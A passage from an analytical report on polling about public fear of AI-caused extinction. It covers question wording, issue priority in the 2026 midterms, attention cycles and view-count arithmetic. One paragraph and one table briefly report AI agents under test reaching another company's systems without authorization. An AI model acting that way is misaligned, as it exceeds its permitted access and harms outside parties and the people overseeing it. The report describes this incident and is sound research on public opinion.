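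Within days YouGov ran a new version. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about the letter to the end. It asked first about human extinction in general, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. Again 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

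So the changes made little difference, at least here, though the critics' theory was reasonable. The test isn't conclusive, because YouGov made all the changes at once and they may have offset one another. Removing the alarming letter should lower concern, while opening with the end of humanity might raise it. A sample of 1,000 could also hide a shift of about three points. Still, question order cannot plausibly account for a spread of 40 points. In the same survey, YouGov tried three wordings of a question about pausing AI development, and support ranged only from 57% to 61%.

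The new version did reveal a problem the critics had missed. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons. That is illogical, since the end of humanity includes every way it could happen. Naming a cause makes people more concerned, which YouGov attributes to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general statement it falls under.

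A quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and a quarter were concerned about it. But when YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three causes from the list, only 2% chose an alien invasion. One in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Some respondents evidently say yes to any danger they are asked about, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

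So if a quarter of respondents call extinction likely, that seems to be weak evidence of real belief, because in this format at least a quarter would say the same about extinction caused by aliens. In 2023, AI scored 19 points higher than aliens on likelihood and 21 points higher on concern, so acquiescence can't fully explain the answers about AI. But Jain's 27% is less convincing without a similar comparison. The 33% in the Ipsos poll is more convincing, because "high risk" is a stronger claim than "somewhat likely" and respondents distinguished between AI risks: 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality.

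### The same question, asked again

The surest way to keep wording effects out of a trend is to ask the same question each time. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys are snapshots. YouGov, however, has repeated its question about concern. The share concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs reports 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

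Concern fell by ten points over about a year and a half and then regained most of the loss. Over a similar period, from April 2023 to December 2025, the Observatory's unprompted figure doubled from 12% to 24%. Even allowing for the Observatory's odd sample, the two series did not move together. The most likely explanation, which is consistent with agenda-setting, is that more people came to think of AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, while the share who find the idea worrying when they hear it hardly changed.

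It also means that Quinnipiac's 73% isn't evidence of a jump from 43%, because both the wording and the pollster changed. On a question that Quinnipiac did repeat, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Repeating YouGov's old question word for word would reveal more about the autumn of 2026 than any new question could.

Comparisons between countries need the same care. Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. 72news.ru lists the shares who see "such risks" from AI as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. But 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, while 48% wanted to pause AI development, so the list almost certainly shows support for a pause under the wrong label. It suggests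 that people in the other four countries listed feel much as Americans do about slowing AI down, but it doesn't show how many of them expect extinction.

### Checking a new poll

These checks take a few minutes and need only the pollster's own release, which is usually a better source than the news story about it.

1. Find the exact question. "Could threaten", "is likely to destroy" and "concerned about" are three different claims.
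2. See whether respondents had to think of AI themselves, choose it from a list or react to it by name. Compare a figure only with others of the same kind.
3. Undo the addition. Quinnipiac's 73% is 38% "very" and 35% "somewhat" concerned, and the stronger answer is less likely to come from people being agreeable.
4. Look for a time limit and for an "if".
5. Look for another danger in the same poll. A figure for AI means more beside one for nuclear war or, better still, alien invasion.
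6. Check who answered and how the pollster found them. For a sample of 300, ignore changes of less than about seven points.
7. Look for an earlier result in the same words from the same pollster. If there isn't one, the poll can't show that opinion has changed, whatever the headline says.

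## Measuring how much the issue matters to people

Far more people think a catastrophe from AI is likely than rank AI among their top issues. In the poll Jain directed for The Argument in May and June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

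By subtraction, another 4% ranked AI high without expecting extinction, so roughly two thirds of the people who prioritized the issue did not expect extinction. About 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI high, barely more than the 5% or 6% of everyone else who did. Rounding makes these shares approximate, but most people who ranked AI high clearly did so for reasons other than fear of extinction.

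### Why a believed danger can rank low

Voters can believe a distant danger is real and still vote on more immediate concerns. Someone in San Francisco can likewise be certain that a big earthquake is coming and still choose a flat by its rent, because the rent is due this month and nobody knows when the earthquake will hit.

Discussing their poll, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll gives this some support, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain also compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison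 fits job losses better than extinction, because voters could not respond to extinction after it happened.

Issues also compete for attention. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling firm Ipsos in 2026 that AI development should slow down. Yet AI does not come up much when people say what is on their minds, according to the Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson in techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026). Tyson attributes this to the limited "oxygen" for top issues in a year with a war with Iran, rising fuel prices and a bitter fight over the presidency.

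If both candidates ignore AI risk, or both promise to be careful, even a very worried voter has to choose between them on other grounds. People who think nothing can be done about a problem, as many apparently did about nuclear war in the 1980s, have little reason to rank it as a high priority.

Part of the gap may come from the difference between the questions. The 27% probably includes more casual answers than the 6%, because few people would put AI in their top two without thinking about it.

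Pollsters measure how much an issue matters to people in three main ways. They ask an open question about the country's biggest problem, have people rate or rank a list of issues, or ask voters what decided their vote.

### Asking without a list

The best-known open-ended question is one Gallup asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers phone a random sample of adults and sort their answers into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages for July 2026 added up to 133%.

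Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which got 1% in April and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July. In July, that was fewer than six people out of 1,200. Complaints about the government and its leaders ranked first that month at 28%, followed by immigration at 12%.

Some answers about AI are probably recorded under other categories. An interviewer who hears "AI is taking our jobs" might file it under unemployment, which had 1% in July, and might file a vaguer complaint under "other non-economic", which had 4%. Even if all those answers had been about AI, which is very unlikely, the total would have been about 5%.

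Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues got 29%, government ethics 9% and immigration 7%. AI did not reach 4%. Both polls came too early to show any effect of the September warnings.

The main advantage of an open question is that it is hard to answer without a real concern. But it also produces very low percentages for issues that plainly matter. In Gallup's September 2022 poll, before the midterms, 4% of Americans named abortion as the country's most important problem. A month later, 42% of voters called abortion extremely important to their vote, as The Center Square's *Economic issues are voters’ top priority, polling finds* reports. Crime got 4% on the first question and 40% on the second. Both issues scored about ten times higher when people rated them from a list than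 when they answered the open question.

Gallup's open question shows that hardly anyone considered AI the country's main problem in the first seven months of 2026. That low figure does not mean Americans are indifferent to AI, since even the environment, a category that includes climate change, was only at 1% in July.

### Rating a list and choosing from it

AI does much better when people rate each issue separately. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters called it very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just above environment and climate policy (41%). The economy ranked first, at 84%. Pew asked a separate question about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

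By this measure, AI matters to voters about as much as climate policy does, and it is above the one-third threshold for a high priority. However, respondents can rate every issue very important. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight of them, and AI was below the average of 51%. The AI figure also includes voters who care about it for any reason, including jobs, schools and fake videos.

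The party split on AI is relatively mild. Pew found that 54% of voters backing Democrats and 34% of those backing Republicans called AI very important, a gap of 20 points, compared with 51 points for environment and climate policy.

Gallup's list of 11 midterm issues included AI, but only together with data centers. Gallup asks whether each issue will be extremely, very, moderately or not that important to a person's vote for Congress. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, the share answering "extremely important" was 50% for both the economy and healthcare, 47% for the war, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change, which came last. AI and data centers ranked tenth, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian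 think tank in Washington, so their share must be between 29% and about 40%.

In the same month, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) measured what Americans thought of the pace of AI development and how highly voters prioritized AI laws. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But only about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About 8 in 10 wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority, and 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war. About as many voters prioritized investigating the Trump administration as prioritized AI laws.

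AI appears to matter more to voters in Emerson College's September poll. NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that the poll put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's voting decisions, along with jobs, tariffs, gas prices and immigration, but behind the Iran war. Emerson ran the poll in the month when AI dominated the news, which may have raised its ranking. An issue can also rank highly only if the pollster lists it as an option, and few pollsters included AI before 2026.

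Asking people to choose a single issue is a much harsher test. In May 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. AI got 1% and government corruption got 15% (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026). A low share doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about an issue. Housing also got 1%, probably because people who care about the cost of a home chose inflation instead.

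Navigator Research is also the reported source of a much more dramatic figure, a rise from 7% to 21% in the priority people give to AI. The battleground survey does not support this, because its four earlier waves had no AI option and it therefore cannot show a trend. A 21% result would be astonishing if people could choose only one issue, but quite believable if they could choose several. Any report of the rise should therefore include the question and the number of choices allowed.

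| How people answered | Pollster, all 2026 | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own words | Gallup, July | Under 0.5% (all technology) | Government 28% |
| Choosing one issue | Navigator Research, May | 1% | Corruption 15% |
| Choosing two issues | Jain, May–June | 6% | 27% think AI extinction likely |
| Rating each as a priority for Congress | AP-NORC, via Boston 25 News, October | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living about 80% |
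| Rating each for their vote | Pew Research Center, October | 44% very important | Economy 84% |

All five results are compatible. If 44 voters in 100 call AI very important, perhaps 6 will put it in their top two and 1 will put it first.

### What voters said in November

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, were the first national elections since the warnings reached a mass audience. Exit pollsters interview people who have voted, some at polling stations on election day and others in the weeks before. In CNN's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor.

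A total of 56% is low compared with other issues. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). Majorities of women, Latinos and young voters went further and told exit pollsters that the cost of living was crucial, according to a second CBS News (2026) report. Voters who had to pick one issue from a list chose the economy most often and the state of democracy next. The order was the same in the Associated Press's voter poll, with the economy at about 4 in 10 and democracy at about 3 in 10, according to Newsbeast's *Δημοσκόπηση AP*. AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, according to the Cato Institute.

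The biggest difficulty is that the phrase "AI and data centers" combines two issues. A retired farmer who expects a new data center to drain his well would tick the same box as a programmer who has read Yudkowsky and worries about superhuman AI. News organisations also interpret the item differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, as if the item were only about data centers.

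Opposition to data centers could account for much of the result. On the eve of the vote, 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). In Pew Research Center's October survey, 61% disliked and 8% liked political leaders who support building data centers nearby. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centers central to their campaigns. People object to data centers largely because of their effects on the environment and local resources, which have little to do with superintelligence.

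The two subjects overlap. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a data center in their community, while those who think it helps society are more open to one. Some people may oppose data centers because they dislike AI. But people can think AI does more harm than good for many reasons, and the exit poll provides no way to distinguish worry about catastrophe from the others.

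The Cato Institute reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor. Ohio voters passed 21 local measures to restrict data centers that day, yet Ohio's share did not stand out, which is modest evidence that local fights over construction do not explain most of the answers. The answers may reflect a national unease about AI, or people may readily call anything they dislike a "major factor".

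Voters also can't reliably say why they voted as they did. The Cato Institute adds that people who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to back the Democrat. The issue may have won some of them over, but a lifelong Democrat who would have voted the same way regardless can also sincerely call AI a major factor, along with corruption, the war and the price of petrol. An exit poll cannot show which of these reasons changed a person's vote.

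### Was it the first AI election?

A memo from the Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, called the midterms the first AI election, and there is some truth to this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Seven months later, more than half of voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor. Successful candidates had campaigned on data centers, and local voters had passed most of the measures against the centers.

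The Cato Institute reads the same election more cautiously, saying only that "maybe" AI played a role in voters' overall approach. It says AI was on many people's minds but was not a defining issue for many. Its best evidence is an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites AI's tenth place on Gallup's list.

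Cato opposes most regulation of AI and has an interest in voters being unconcerned about it, just as an advocacy group has an interest in their being worried. Still, Cato's reading fits the evidence better on what decided people's votes. Fewer than one voter in a hundred put AI first, and nearly everyone was angry about prices that year, so AI probably did not decide many contests. The memo's phrase is fair if it means that candidates could win applause by talking about AI, mostly by opposing data centers.

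Neither reading is much evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because a voter can be furious about AI without ever having thought about extinction. Jain's poll suggests that most people who rank AI high do so for other reasons.

### How much of the 23% might be fear of catastrophe?

No exit poll measures this, but we can estimate it roughly by stating some assumptions. The calculation takes two steps, starting with the 23% who called AI and data centers crucial.

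1. Take out the people moved mainly by data centers. No poll divides the two subjects, so this is a guess. Suppose that half were moved mainly by AI itself, and try a third and two thirds as well.
2. Take out the people moved by AI for reasons other than catastrophe. In Jain's poll about 2 of the 6 percentage points who ranked AI in their top two also thought extinction likely, which is a third. Because of rounding, the 2 could be anything from 1 to 3, so the share could be as low as a sixth or as high as a half.

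The middle estimate is 23% × 1/2 × 1/3, or just under 4% of voters.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved mainly by AI, not data centers | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Of those, moved by catastrophic risk | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| What is left of the 23% "crucial" | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| What is left of the 56% "crucial" or "major" | 3% | 9% | 19% |

The bottom row is less reliable because it is based on the assumption that people who called the issue only "major" have the same mix of motives as those who called it "crucial".

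The second step could be wrong in either direction. A third may be too high, because people who think extinction is likely may not base their vote on it. It may also be too low, because Jain's question leaves out people who put the chance at 10% and consider that bad enough, as well as those who fear a permanent loss of human power in which everyone survives. Jain also asked before September. If that month's warnings gave people who already cared about AI a new reason to care, the share would have grown by November.

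Even so, getting from 23% to 8% takes generous assumptions, and under the middle estimate catastrophic risk would be crucial to about 4% of voters. Pew's 44% needs no correction for data centers, and taking the same third of it leaves about 15% who call AI very important and also expect extinction. That is less than half the share who say environment and climate policy is very important to their vote.

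Pollsters could replace most of this guesswork by asking about AI and data centers separately, and then asking everyone who called AI crucial to say in their own words what about AI matters to their vote.

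## Telling a lasting rise from a burst of news

Three of the polls on extinction date from the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the subject was all over the news, so they can't show what people will think once the coverage fades.

A rise in attention or concern is lasting if the level some months after the peak is still higher than it was before the peak. Comparing the later level with the peak will always show a decline, even if the issue ends up far better known than it was before.

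### The issue-attention cycle

The standard account of such bursts is *Up and down with ecology* (1972). In it, Anthony Downs argued that American attention to domestic problems rises and falls in a regular five-stage pattern that has little to do with whether the problems are getting worse.

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event makes the public notice, as the city riots of 1965 to 1967 did. Simonpoli (2023) adds the murder of George Floyd as a recent example. Downs thought that Americans at this stage are also confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
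3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice. They also find that part of the problem comes from things millions of people enjoy, as smog comes from driving.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away because it frightens them, and some get bored. Meanwhile another problem is usually entering its second stage and takes their attention.
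5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes set up during the excitement usually survive it.

Downs's theory predicts that headlines will fade, but that attention will stay higher on average in the fifth stage than it was in the first. A collapse in coverage within a month is therefore very weak evidence that the public has forgotten the issue.

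Downs relied on his impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982, such as new agencies, mergers and closures. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and in five areas activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before. That average looks a little high because it includes education, where activity was still rising in the 1970s, and leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and then fell back to about its old level. Welfare is a clearer example, with about 9 changes a decade before its peak in the 1960s and 25 in the decade after. But governments rarely abolish agencies, so these figures probably overstate how long ordinary people stay interested.

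According to Downs, the problems that go through the cycle directly harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting in themselves. Catastrophic risk from AI fits the first two descriptions, since nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe and many people like using AI. About half of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, and in the October 2025 survey that SmarterArticles describes, 85% of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful. The risk doesn't fit the third description well, because a machine that might kill everyone is exciting. Developers also keep releasing more capable systems, each of which could cause a new incident. Public attention should therefore return to AI risk more often than to a problem like poor public transport.

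### Spring 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites and found that coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. Journalists also increasingly linked AI with danger.

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it. The heads of the main AI companies, who had not backed the March letter (Los Angeles Times, 2023), signed this statement, which made no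 specific demands of them.

A tenfold rise in AI news does not mean warnings rose as much, because extinction was only a small part of that year's coverage. In the Swedish press, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a large increase in articles about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition in policing, and a smaller increase in articles about long-term risks. Most of the articles made no argument about risk. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, American television stations ran chatbot stories almost daily, but business channels led the coverage, with CNBC running the most.

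Then people began to discuss the subject less. By late 2024 YouGov's measure of concern had fallen by ten points. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 episode of a Canadian podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recalls in its introduction that people moved on to using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. That is close to what Downs would have expected in his third and fourth stages.

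Some of the attention lasted. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a hostile account, notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the May extinction statement's warning in September of the same year. Unprompted awareness in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys roughly doubled between December 2022 and April 2024. This is the pattern Downs described, although most of the rise came before the statement.

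### Autumn 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

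No outside event set off this burst. The book's timing was also unlucky, because a gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk six days before it appeared. *Death, hear me call your name* (Igordebraga, Shuipzv3 and colleagues, 2025), Wikipedia's traffic report for those weeks, has Kirk's photograph at the top.

Soares said a year later that the message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. The following March, the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk, and he told the same reporters that he had expected it to have a bigger impact. Resignations had no more impact. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and criticised its safety culture, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma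 left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in the first 48 hours.

Yet it seems awareness can grow slowly without a large burst of news. The Observatory's figure for unprompted awareness rose nine points between April 2024 and December 2025. The book and the statement may have contributed, but so may other events in those 20 months. In October 2025, 63% of Americans in the survey that SmarterArticles describes already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

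### Summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, reports emerged that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Similar reports about Anthropic's models followed, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter supporting tools to pace development. The public responded, but only to a limited extent. *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, found that searches for "Hugging Face" in Hungary rose in August and September. Searches for Altman and Amodei rose in September, but were almost invisible on a chart beside searches for the names of chatbots.

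On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

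Coxon was not well known. He had joined X in January and Anthropic in May. According to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, he redrafted the thread several times with a friend, asked about ten people to share it and hoped it would go "a bit viral". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with 50,000 followers, shared it within ten minutes. Critics pointed to this early help from people who already believed the warning and called the affair a publicity operation, as Ough (2026) describes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. The early help explains how the post started to spread, but it can't explain most of the views, which far outnumbered the followers of the people Coxon asked.

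Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* judged that this made the warning far more explosive, which is plausible because an employer can more easily dismiss a recruit who leaves after four months than someone who still leads the work. Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported the account, and one, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

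Critics questioned how much Coxon could know. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Gary Marcus was more careful in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was well placed to say what his colleagues thought, but that other parts of the thread were speculative and the media rarely separated the two. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compared the alarm with older prophecies, including the belief after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. These failed predictions are a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, though one could as easily list warnings that people wrongly ignored.

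The story spread beyond X. Hindustan Times describes two parents approaching Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey match to ask what was going on. A minister in Miami got questions at Bible study. A counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats, where a few friends agreed and others thought she was "the weird friend". Reporters went looking for these anecdotes in the busiest week, but they are evidence that ordinary people were raising the subject themselves, which view counts can't provide.

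Lichtenberg offers two reasons why Coxon's post spread when earlier ones had not. The first is that public opinion had turned against data centers in February and March, so the audience was already suspicious of the industry. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. July's incidents and Hubinger's support probably helped too. With only one burst of this size to study, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

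Downs expected alarm in his second stage to come with confidence in a quick solution. That confidence was missing here, as Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. If discouragement helps end bursts of news, its early presence could have shortened this one.

| | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2025 | Summer and autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ChatGPT and the more powerful models that followed | A book and a statement | Reports of agents acting without authorization, then a resignation |
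| Messenger | Researchers, then company heads | Campaigners, scientists and celebrities | Current and former Anthropic staff |
| Size | AI news up tenfold in six months, mostly not about extinction | Small | Over 90 million views of one post in 24 hours |
| Duration | About six months | A few weeks | July to at least September, with a peak lasting days |
| What remained | Official use of the extinction warning; 15% naming AI unprompted a year later | 24% naming AI unprompted that December | Not yet clear |

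### How fast the attention halved

Several outlets recorded the view count of Coxon's post as it grew, which is enough to estimate how quickly interest fell. Suppose that the number of new views per hour halves every *h* hours. If the post has *v* views after *t* hours and will eventually have *V*, then

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*V* / (*V* − *v*))

Kleine Zeitung reports more than 90 million views after 24 hours and 171 million some days later. If 171 million was close to the final total, *h* = 24 × 0.693 / ln(171/81), or about 22 hours.

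Other counts provide a check. Axios reported over 110 million views after about a day, and Forlini reported over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, at most 46 hours after the post. Views may have kept rising after that, so the table also shows the results for a final total of 200 million.

| Count used | Halving time if the total was 171 million | If it was 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million at 24 hours | 22 hours | 28 hours |
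| 110 million at 24 hours | 16 hours | 21 hours |
| 150 million at 46 hours | 15 hours | 23 hours |

New views of the post therefore halved roughly once a day. At that rate, a week after the peak, the post would be getting less than 1% as many new views per hour as it did at the peak.

This measures how long one post held attention, but public interest in an issue can last longer. Hubinger's reply kept the story going the next day, and Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown renewed it that weekend. The same calculation is not possible for 2023 or 2025, because those bursts of news did not center on a single post with a public counter, and the studies of 2023 news add up articles over months.

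Wikipedia page views would allow a fair comparison of all three. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how long attention to an event lasts by dividing a year of views of its Wikipedia article by the views on the busiest day. By the same arithmetic, attention to Coxon's post lasted 171/90, or 1.9 days. For a subject with a long-standing article, such as existential risk from AI, it makes sense to subtract the usual daily views first. The most important test is whether those usual views are higher six months after the burst than before it.

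### Search figures that mislead

Searching takes more effort than scrolling, so search data ought to be better evidence of interest. In practice the published figures are often unusable.

Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000%, or about 51-fold, from August to September 2026. The starting point is unknown because Google Trends publishes only an index of relative interest, not the number of searches. If 20 people typed those exact words in August, about 1,000 did in September.

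Absolute search counts can be even less reliable. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* describes a study by a gambling website that put American searches for "superintelligence" at 45,600 a year and for "AI in healthcare" at about 250,000. The study is unreliable, because it gives a national total of 1.13 million searches for all its AI terms, yet its figures for California, Texas, New York, Wyoming and Vermont alone add up to slightly more than that.

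Words also change meaning. President Trump signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* found that American searches for the term roughly tripled at one point. Anyone who uses those searches to measure worry about superhuman AI will mistake interest in the president's new term for worry.

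Little evidence supports even careful search indexes. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined searches for 20 AI terms into an index and compared it with the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it came from three points in time. Three pairs of random numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 60% of the time.

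Wikipedia views have fewer of these problems. Wolfram (2026) prefers them because they are open and specific to a topic and a language, unlike the figures that platforms choose to publish. But a surge in views may be spread over several articles, in this case perhaps those on Coxon, Anthropic and superintelligence.

### Views are not people

Kleine Zeitung writes that 171 million people read Coxon's message. Lichtenberg treats an earlier count of views as a count of more than 100 million accounts. Neither claim follows from the number of views. Even if every view had come from a different person, the total would include people all over the world, so dividing it by the US population would not give the share of Americans who had heard the warning.

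Other actions took more commitment and were much less common. Coxon had almost 300,000 followers after the post, or one for every 570 views. *It's election season!*, by Igordebraga, Hason-LEK-SIN and QuicoleJR, reports that the most-read English Wikipedia article in the last week of October was about the actor Patrick Stewart, with 4.7 million views. Coxon's post had 36 times as many, but that ratio doesn't measure relative public interest, because people choose to open an encyclopedia article, while X shows posts to people who may have come for something else.

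A post can also be viewed very widely and have little lasting effect. In February 2026, an AI investor's post about the pace of progress, "Something Big Is Happening", got well over 100 million views (Stewartson, 2026, *AI could kill all humans!*). The next month, the Canadian podcast asked why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. The investor's post was about AI progress, so the comparison with Coxon is imperfect, but it is a reason not to treat 100 million views as a turning point.

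Editors choose stories partly because other editors are running them, so 50 articles about one resignation may contain the same few facts. Those articles are good evidence that newsrooms care, but not necessarily that the public does.

### What had lasted by December

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again at the end of September whether AI will do more harm or more good in daily life, and the answers barely changed. The biggest AI story of the year had broken three weeks before the second poll, so it had not noticeably turned people against AI in general by then.

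This is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. A teacher could become afraid of superintelligence and still expect AI to save her an hour of marking. Some of the people who took Coxon's warning most seriously probably disliked AI already and had answered "more harm" in March, so they could not switch to that answer later.

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the research nonprofit METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. This bears directly on Coxon's warning about a race to self-improving superintelligence. Mother Jones notes that the report came out while the midterms dominated the news, which is consistent with Downs's fourth stage.

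Alarm among specialists was rising at the time. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. His warning was more urgent than Hubinger's, and he is at least as senior, but it seems to have drawn far less attention. How frightening a warning is evidently doesn't determine how much attention it gets.

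Even without the election, the report might have drawn little attention, because METR's finding was technical, Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI soon published richer data showing only a small speed-up in its own models' progress. Mother Jones did cover the report for a general audience about two weeks later. That is more coverage than most technical reports on AI are likely to get, and it fits the occasional revivals of interest in Downs's fifth stage.

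A better test would be to repeat the Observatory's unprompted question in the spring of 2027, when the September headlines are half a year old. The last result was 34%, in the summer of 2026, and with 300 people in each survey:

- above about 42% would be a clear rise, and the burst would be the obvious explanation
- close to 34% would mean that the burst had left no measurable trace in unprompted awareness
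- below about 26% would suggest that the summer figure was itself inflated, perhaps by the news about Hugging Face

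## Checking whether politicians and institutions have taken it up

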